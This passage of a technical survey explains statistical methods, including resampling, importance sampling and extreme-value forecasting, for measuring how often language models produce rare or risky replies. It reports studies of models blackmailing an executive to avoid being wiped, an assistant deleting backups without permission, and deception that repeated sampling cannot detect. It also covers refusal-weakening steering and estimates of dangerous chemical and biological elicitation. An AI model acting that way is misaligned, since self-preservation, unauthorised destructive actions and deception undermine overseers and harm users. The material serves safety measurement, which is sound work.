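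In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow and colleagues measured this noise in two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a short version of MMLU. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes longer chains of thought, at every sentence. They drew 200 continuations from each token above the 5% threshold and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total, or nearly nine million per question for each model.

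As in the earlier test on two questions, the noise fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws. With hundreds of draws, most curves became smooth, with a few sharp steps between long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, so the jaggedness seen with fewer draws was mostly sampling noise.

Because of this pattern, neighbouring positions usually carry nearly the same information, so a researcher can combine them. Combining positions from opposite sides of a fork risks a misleading result. In the server example, averaging the 25% before the fork with the 5% after it would give 15%, which is wrong for both sides.

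*Forking Fast* therefore first looks for change points, which are positions where the distribution shifts abruptly. An algorithm called PELT divides the reply into the segments that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j) + \beta m$$

Here *C* measures how badly a single distribution fits all the outcomes in a segment, *m* is the number of change points, and *β* is the penalty for each one. Without the penalty, the algorithm could treat every chance fluctuation as a fork, but if the penalty is too high, it misses real forks.

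The method then pools outcomes only within each segment between change points, giving nearby positions more weight. If ten positions before the fork each have 20 draws and a true deletion rate of 25%, pooling them with equal weight reduces the standard error from 9.7 to 3.1 percentage points. The software chooses the penalty and the width of the pooling window by setting aside some of the draws and checking which values predict them best.

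The next table shows how many times more unsmoothed draws it would take to match the accuracy of the smoothed estimates for Llama.

| Draws per token | Resampling at every token | Resampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The gains are largest with few draws. Checking fewer positions also saves money, but it makes the results less accurate near forks. With 30 draws, the error there (measured as total variation distance) rose from 0.067 with four-token spacing to 0.159 with 16-token spacing.

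Smoothing helped least at large forks, which are usually the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. When Bigelow and colleagues counted all forks with steps of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, the smoothed data were more accurate than the raw data around them. The advantage disappeared when they counted only steps above 0.15, and above 0.20 the raw data were slightly more accurate, although only 21 questions had forks that large. The step after "I can" in the server example is about 0.27, which is above all three thresholds. A sensible approach is to use the smoothed curve to find candidate forks, then draw many more continuations at those positions and report the raw rates.

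The method's 90% intervals are also unreliable. On the questions used to develop the method, they contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the paper recommends using the point estimates alone. All the questions had five possible outcomes (four answers and "other"), and continuations were at most 400 tokens long for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. It is unknown whether the curves are as smooth for long, open-ended replies from larger models. According to the paper, an autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, which is another reason for independent replication.

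### Resampling reasoning steps

A single token is often too small a unit for studying a long chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues resampled whole sentences instead. Their main test was a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations from each sentence position.

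To measure how much a sentence mattered, they compared the outcomes after the original sentence with the outcomes after replacements that differed in meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{different sentence}) \,\|\, P(\text{outcome} \mid S_i)\big)$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The software used embeddings to measure differences in meaning.

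A model may also express the removed idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling wherever the idea came back and counted the rounds until it stopped returning, a number they call resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. If blackmail were a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% rate, that would be a change of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had higher importance.

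The result for plans partly follows from how the effect is measured. We can tell whether an idea reappears only once the whole chain exists, and chains that never mention a blackmail plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. Selecting chains this way would be more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing.

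But the finding doesn't show that self-preservation played no part in the blackmail. Even with the sentences gone, the system prompt still instructed the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues don't treat the finding as definitive either, since a model's internal computations may differ from its written reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how sentences in Qwen3-8B's chain of thought affected its decision on whether to interview a job applicant. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. Statements that the applicant was overqualified did make rejection more likely. The researchers generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from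 each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This method suits questions about a general pattern better than 100 draws from a few chains.

### Influences without a forking point

Some influences build up gradually, so the alternatives don't diverge at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 chains of thought, each for a different question, that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and drew 100 continuations, then repeated this with more and more of the chain.

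The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. A search for sudden changes could miss this gradual influence completely, even though the influence changed the final answer.

### What resampling shows about causes

Comparing continuations from two tokens at the same position works like a randomised experiment. In the server example, the text up to and including "I" is identical, so it can't explain why the deletion rate is 98% after "will" and 5% after "can". If there are enough draws to rule out chance, the choice of token caused the difference for that model, prefix and settings.

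If a developer blocked "will" at that position, the deletion rate after this opening would fall from 25% to about 4.5%. The block may not prevent deletions in replies that begin differently, such as "Deleting the old backups now", so the developer would have to sample those too.

A sentence with no measured effect may still have mattered. Suppose the assistant notes in its reasoning that the backups are out of date, and later that the user has copies elsewhere, and either statement is enough to make it delete the backups. Removing either one alone would leave the deletion rate unchanged, so the researcher would have to remove both to see their effect.

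Resampling also can't show what happens inside the model. Yang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations just after it processed each candidate token. The classifiers could predict better than chance which of two tokens would more often lead to a correct answer, and could outperform the tokens' own probabilities. Using the classifiers to choose tokens during generation also improved the chance of success. The activations therefore contain some information about where a token leads before the model writes the continuation, but finding it requires access to the model's weights.

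## Estimating replies too rare to appear in a sample

Even a sample as large as Deployment Simulation's couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. But an assistant that answers a billion messages a day would give a one-in-a-million reply about a thousand times a day. To estimate rates this low, researchers have to use more information about each sampled reply than whether it shows the behaviour.

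### Scoring a reply the model never gave

A researcher who can run the model directly can also score a reply written by hand in a single pass. If the log-probabilities for a particular delete command add up to −13.8, the model would produce that command about once in a million attempts.

However, the score covers only one wording. Suppose the assistant could delete the backups with any of 2,000 commands, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of deletion would then be 0.2%, or 2,000 times the score of any one command. The score is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, often a very loose one, and scoring more wordings raises it.

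Leaving out the end marker also raises the score, but some replies that start with the supplied words may not show the behaviour. For example, "I will delete the old backups" could continue with "if you agree", and the score would no longer be a lower bound on deletions without permission.

A high score is therefore good evidence of a risk, but a low score is poor evidence of safety.

### Sampling from a less cautious model

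Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a whole behaviour with importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration:

$$\hat P(B \mid h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p(y^{(i)} \mid h)}{q(y^{(i)} \mid h)}\,\mathbf{1}[y^{(i)} \in B]$$

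Here *p* is the original model, *q* is the altered copy, and the last factor is 1 if the grader finds behaviour *B* in the reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model deletes the backups once in 10,000 replies and the altered copy does so half the time. A researcher who drew 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no deletions, but would see about 250 in 500 replies from the copy. The weights on those deletions would average 0.0002, so the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000.

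Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering, which changes its internal activations along a chosen direction. For harmful requests, they weaken the direction associated with refusing. Too strong a change makes the replies' weights very uneven, as also happens when researchers reweight long replies to another temperature. One remedy is to let the altered copy write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so that the later tokens cancel out of the weight.

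They tested this on 313 harmful requests with five open-weight models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request mostly agreed with the rates in 10,000 ordinary draws, and the paper reports an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. Checking a single reply per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 ordinary draws each. Grading errors could account for some of that rise. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of requests that received only harmless replies would still appear to have at least one harmful reply.

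The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the ordinary draws contained no harmful reply. It therefore provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate with no sign of error. If the altered copy almost never produces a kind of harmful reply that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

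*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of the altered copy. It periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the behaviour. Methods like this generally keep the estimate correct by adjusting weights. For example, the software might replace a partial reply of weight 0.01 with ten copies of weight 0.001 each and continue each copy separately.

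It is hard to know which partial replies to favour. The ideal guide would be each one's probability of ending in the behaviour, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this is the number the researcher wants to estimate. Training a predictor would require examples of the behaviour, which ordinary sampling rarely finds. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations instead, so their method also requires access to the weights.

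### Forecasting the worst query

An accurate estimate for one prefix may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, and the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. A company therefore needs to know about the worst prefixes its users will send, most of which it has never tested.

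Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast this from a small test set. They call each prefix a query and convert its elicitation probability for the behaviour, *p*<sub>*B*</sub>(*h*), into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_B(h))$$

The score rises with the probability but has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can't give a probability above 1. Probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 50% have scores of −1.93, −1.53 and 0.37.

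Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is a linear function of the score:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to values of *n* larger than the test set.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds *x* is

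$$1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when *x* is large. Its logarithm is −*x*/*β* + *μ*/*β*, which is a straight line. But maxima can also follow one of two other distributions, for which the line would bend. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as training continues. They don't prove that it applies.

Since ln(1/*n*) is −ln *n*, solving for the score gives

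$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p = \exp\!\left(-e^{-Q(n)}\right)$$

The paper prints ln *n* − *b* in the first formula, which has the wrong sign.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −15.58.

| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
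| One in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| One in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| One in 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

With the printed sign, the formula would forecast 99% for the one-in-100,000 query and 97% for the one-in-100 query, whose measured value was 0.1%. The sign is probably only a misprint, because the paper's forecasts of the worst query were off by less than 0.02 on average.

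The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the measured value for the one-in-1,000 query had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 4%; at 2%, it would be 29%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but the highest scores still depend on which queries happened to be in the test set.

The 13% also describes a single very risky query, not the chance that the behaviour occurs somewhere. Jones and colleagues calculate that chance separately, as the aggregate risk:

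$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_B(h_i)\bigr)$$

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models from 2024, and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials. Measuring the true elicitation probability of every query would have been too expensive, so Jones and colleagues used three proxies:

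1. The probability of one fixed sentence that contains the harmful information. This takes one pass per query but misses every other wording.
2. The probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. This is as cheap and gives higher values, but it assumes that a user can write the start of the model's reply.
3. The share of sampled replies that contain the keyword. This comes closest to the behaviour and costs the most, although a refusal that mentions the keyword would also count.

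Most of the results rely on the first two. The researchers simulated deployments by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast values for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then comparing the forecasts with the measured values. They also tried a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The forecasts of aggregate risk went up to 500,000 queries, including repeats.

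| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and the paper provides no uncertainty estimate to help a company tell whether its own forecast is reliable.

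The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but even a perfect estimate of the true one-in-*n* level would be too low about 63% of the time, because the highest of *n* queries exceeds that level that often. By this standard, the line overestimates more than the paper suggests, though overestimating is the better error for a safety test.

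A smaller test used the third proxy, with 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the worst query in the test set would remain the worst. This is encouraging because the measure allows for different wordings. However, the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and probabilities well below 1% are hard to measure with so few replies.

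The researchers also varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter is the probability of the whole behaviour. The average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they averaged over ten questions, neither method was clearly better. The questions were artificial, and a model may choose an option on a test that it would not act on as an assistant.

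In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. Real users change what they ask, especially if they are trying to get around a model's refusals.

Later work has extended the method more than retested it. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover all wordings. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same 309 requests were probably in both parts. The test therefore shows little about requests on new subjects.

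### When the prefix is rare

Suppose the assistant is almost certain to delete backups without asking if a folder has one particular name, which appears on one server in a million. At prefixes without that name, deletion has a negligible probability. Scoring a delete command at one of these prefixes would not reveal the problem, and neither would the ten highest scores in a test set, unless the set happened to include that name.

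In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare prefixes in isolation. The task, which they call low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model will output a given token when its input tokens are drawn at random according to simple rules. The model always outputs the most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the input.

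The experiments used three small models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use roughly 65,000 model runs. Plain sampling would almost never find such a token in that many runs, so the best constant guess stood in for it.

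Two methods use importance sampling on inputs instead of replies. The first changes the probability of each input token independently. The second, based on Metropolis–Hastings, changes one token at a time while taking the whole input into account. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values without looking for an input that triggers the token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

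The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

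Importance sampling did best. Both kinds of method beat the constant guess, though the bell curve did so only barely. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random.

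The ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before calculating the loss, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. When they reran the comparison without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates tended to be too high. Their own method, which searches the space of activations in stages, was less biased. But QLD did better when the loss penalised underestimates heavily, as a test for catastrophic failures probably should.

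These experiments use tiny models, random inputs and single-token outputs, so they are very different from an assistant with access to a server. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that setting with a method that needs only a model's replies. The method finds the prompts with the most extreme replies, generates variations of them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. For example, three steps that each keep 10% of the prompts, followed by a final share of 20%, give 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

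Eshra and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often a prompt leads to an excessively long reply, using as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from a mathematical distribution over token strings rather than from users, so the researchers present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

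## What the spread says about the model

If a model's 20 answers to the same question fall into five types, the model may lack the information to answer it, the question may have five good answers, or its wording may be so loose that the answers address different questions. A table of each type's share looks the same in all three cases. A narrow spread is just as hard to interpret, because 20 matching answers could come from correct information, from an error the model learned in training, or from training that favoured one phrasing.

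### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it belongs to the situation, like the roll of a die, and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) illustrates the difference with a request to name a way of measuring the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. One sampled reply might name the distance ladder, which uses stars and supernovae of known brightness, and another might name the delays in light from quasars behind a gravitational lens. Both are right, so this variation is aleatoric. If the model had too little knowledge of astronomy, its replies might instead propose tracking the colour of moonlight reflected off asteroids, or say that it can't help, and that variation would be epistemic.

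The usual formula for this division compares the model with other versions of itself:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta, p_{\tilde\theta})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p_\theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta})\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model's distribution over reply types, and θ̃ stands for other weights that training on the same data could plausibly have produced. CE is the cross-entropy, and *H* is the semantic entropy. The epistemic term measures how far the model's distribution is from those of models with weights θ̃.

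The next table gives both terms, in nats, for a question with two possible answers, A and B.

| The model's draws | What the other versions would do | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | The same | 0.69 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | Half give A 90% of the time, half give B 90% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| A 99%, B 1% | The same | 0.06 | 0 |
| A 99%, B 1% | Half do the same, half give B 99% of the time | 0.06 | 2.25 |

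Samples from one model can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, because any number of them only estimates *p*<sub>θ</sub>. The fourth row also shows that a model can give almost the same answer every time and still have high epistemic uncertainty.

The word "aleatoric" is misleading here because *H* includes every kind of variation within one model. A guess about moonlight raises *H* just as much as a second valid method does. This is why semantic entropy can detect wrong answers even though it counts as aleatoric in the formula. The tests that showed this mostly used questions with one right answer, where a wide spread of meanings usually indicates missing knowledge. When a request has many good answers, the same score is much weaker evidence of that.

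Training a large model many times would take an enormous amount of compute, so some researchers look for epistemic uncertainty in a single model by showing it one of its own answers and asking the question again. Park and Cho work through one such measure, the mutual information between successive answers. The measure is based on the assumption that answers drawn from the true distribution would be independent of each other, so any dependence counts as a lack of knowledge. If a model's first answer is equally likely to be A or B, and it repeats that answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If the first answer has no effect on the second, the mutual information is 0.

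The assumption can fail for a request like the one about the Hubble constant. If a model has learned two methods and its context shows that it has already named one, it may name the other to be helpful. If it always did so, the measure would reach 0.69, its maximum for two equally common answers, even though the model had learned both methods. Park and Cho present the measure as a worked example and don't recommend it over alternatives.

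An easier check is to make the request more specific, for example by asking for a method that uses quasars. If the sampled replies then agree, much of the original spread probably came from the open-ended request. In the server example, a researcher could add a line saying that other copies of the backups exist. This check isn't conclusive either, since the added text may include a fact that the model didn't know.

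### Errors that every draw repeats

Semantic entropy detects confabulations, the arbitrary errors that change from draw to draw, but not errors that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues list three cases that it won't catch:

- Training has given the model false facts or a faulty way of reasoning.
- The model's training doesn't apply to the new setting.
- The model is engaging in what they call "deliberate" deception, in quotation marks.

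They think these cases involve different mechanisms from confabulation and need different solutions. More samples would only make the researcher more certain of what the model will answer.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, confabulates on 100, and repeats a learned error on the other 100. A perfect filter for high entropy would remove the 100 confabulations and lower the error rate from 20% to 11%. The remaining errors would all have low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that the method lets a user rule out a "careless error" with moderate confidence.

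Deception is the most worrying of the three for safety. If the assistant in the server example deleted the backups, the semantic entropy would be 0 whether it denied the deletion in all 20 draws or admitted it in all 20. The researcher has to check the server to find out whether the replies are true.

### D-models and E-models

A high probability for each token doesn't guarantee a narrow range of outcomes. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a target distribution and asked each for a single long list of numbers drawn from it. One target was 70% for the number 2 and 10% each for 1, 3 and 4. The other was 20% for the number 4 and 10% each for eight other numbers. The paper recorded each model's probabilities at each step and the frequencies in the finished list, and averaged the results over ten lists.

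Four models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) put nearly all the probability on one number at each step, whatever the target. Their highest token probability generally averaged more than 0.9. The other four (Mistral Small, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) had flatter probabilities that came closer to the target. The researchers call the first group D-models, for "deterministic", and the second E-models, for "exploratory". The table shows the average difference from the target per number.

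| Comparison with the target | D-models | E-models |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbers, probabilities at each step | 0.179 | 0.101 |
| Four numbers, frequencies in the list | 0.113 | 0.082 |
| Nine numbers, probabilities at each step | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| Nine numbers, frequencies in the list | 0.024 | 0.031 |

In the nine-number task, the D-models were further from the target at each step, but their finished lists matched it slightly better. Both can happen because a list that repeatedly counts from 1 to 9 has an almost certain next number at every step, yet contains all nine numbers equally often. A log-probability near 0 means the next token is almost certain given the text so far, but the model might still write different text if it started again.

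Gu, Pang and colleagues conclude that models sample more accurately from flatter distributions. Part of this result comes from their measure, which divides the total difference by the number of possible values. In total variation distance, the E-models' lists were 0.16 from the four-number target and 0.14 from the nine-number target, a small difference. The D-models' lists differed more, at 0.23 from the four-number target and 0.11 from the nine-number target.

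It is unclear how D-models get the frequencies roughly right. They may keep a running count and raise the probability of any number that is behind its quota. The researchers found almost no correlation between how far a number was behind and the change in its probability at the next step. They suggest that D-models follow an overall plan instead, but they didn't test this directly, and the correlation result rules out only a simple linear form of the quota idea.

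The two labels describe behavior within one reply, so they may not predict the spread across separate draws. GPT-4o is labeled an E-model here, but it chose A in all 200 separate calls when Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and current models may not fall into the same two groups.

### How post-training narrows replies

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually with example conversations and human ratings of replies. It could narrow the spread of replies by favouring one good answer over others that people like equally well.

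In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a possible mechanism. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and compared them with scores from reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training. The scores matched the ratings less closely for replies that people considered about equally good. Training on such scores could make one reply more likely at the expense of another that people like just as much.

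Their main experiment measured how similar replies are. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and drew 50 replies per request from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They measured the cosine similarity between the replies' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

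#### What counts as similar

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired replies to unrelated requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. They call this only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It measures the similarity of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.

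They used replies from 43 of the original models and identified pairs with different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, label the text. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling. Between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in the original study with min-p sampling. So the models repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition than the first comparison suggests.

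The original study's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, replies from 25 models formed two visible regions, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had the metaphors labelled in replies from the 43 models, 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% involved weaving. In 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, 80.5% contained a river. Most replies share one idea, but the rest are scattered over many small groups rather than forming a second large one. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

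Neither study can show whether the models are less varied than people, who have also long described time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The resemblance between models also limits another way to look for epistemic uncertainty. A researcher who can't retrain a model might ask several other models the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. But if the models learned from overlapping data, or from each other's output, they may share an error. Jiang and colleagues mention both as possible reasons for the similarity they found.

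#### Comparing models before and after

*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't identify post-training as the cause, and its authors leave open whether the repetition comes from the original training data, from alignment or from something else. A more direct test is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) does this for Llama 2 and Llama 3, in sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Its measure is the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

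$$B(h) = e^{\bar H(h)}$$

A branching factor of 2 means that, on average, the model's choice of next token is as open as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Small differences in branching factor compound over a reply. For 40 tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to about a trillion equally likely replies, and a branching factor of 1.5 corresponds to about 11 million.

According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on this work, base models spread probability over a wide range of options at the start of a reply, while post-training sharply concentrates it on fewer options for the first tokens. Written reasoning extends this concentration to later positions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the post-trained models received their prompts in a chat format, so the prefixes differed too.

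The branching factor measures variety in wording, so it falls whether post-training removes harmless synonyms or settles a meaningful choice, such as the one between "I can" and "I will" in the server example. The researcher still has to sort the replies by type to see whether anything important changed.

### Draws and rewordings

Repeated draws from one prefix measure only how much the replies vary for that exact wording. A model may answer one wording consistently and still answer another differently, as with the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues paraphrased.

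A crossed design measures both kinds of variation by taking several draws for every wording. Schaeffer and colleagues crossed six wordings of their request for a metaphor with 12 topics and 15 models, and drew 50 replies for each combination, for a total of 54,000. One wording was the plain request, and the other five also asked for creativity, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

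The poet wording had the largest effect on effective rank, which measures how many directions the embeddings spread in. Effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models pooled. Some of this extra variety was only in the phrasing. The most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of replies that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, which makes the count of ideas less certain.

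These wordings were meant to increase variety, so the results don't show how sensitive replies are to ordinary paraphrases. To measure that, the researcher would write several requests with the same meaning. In the server example, suppose four paraphrases of the user's request lead to 1, 3, 5 and 11 deletions in 20 draws each. The overall rate is still 25%, but the rates for individual wordings range from 5% to 55%.

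Some of that difference is sampling noise. With *J* wordings and *K* draws for each, the variance due to wording is approximately

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{K-1}$$

where *p̂*<sub>*j*</sub> is the measured rate for wording *j*, and *s*² is the sample variance of those rates. In the example, *s*² is 0.047 and the correction for noise is 0.008, leaving 0.039. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between wordings.

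Wording then accounts for about 19% of the variance in whether a reply deletes the backups, and the random draw accounts for the other 81%. A company could still probably reduce deletions by changing how its software phrases such requests. The estimate is rough because it uses only four paraphrases, and adding more paraphrases would improve it far more than adding more draws.

### Interviews about a model's preferences

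The difference between draws and wordings also matters when people interview a model about itself. *What Makes a Welfare Eval Good*, an essay by the nonprofit research institute Anima Labs, discusses how to assess the welfare of language models, in case they have experiences that matter morally.

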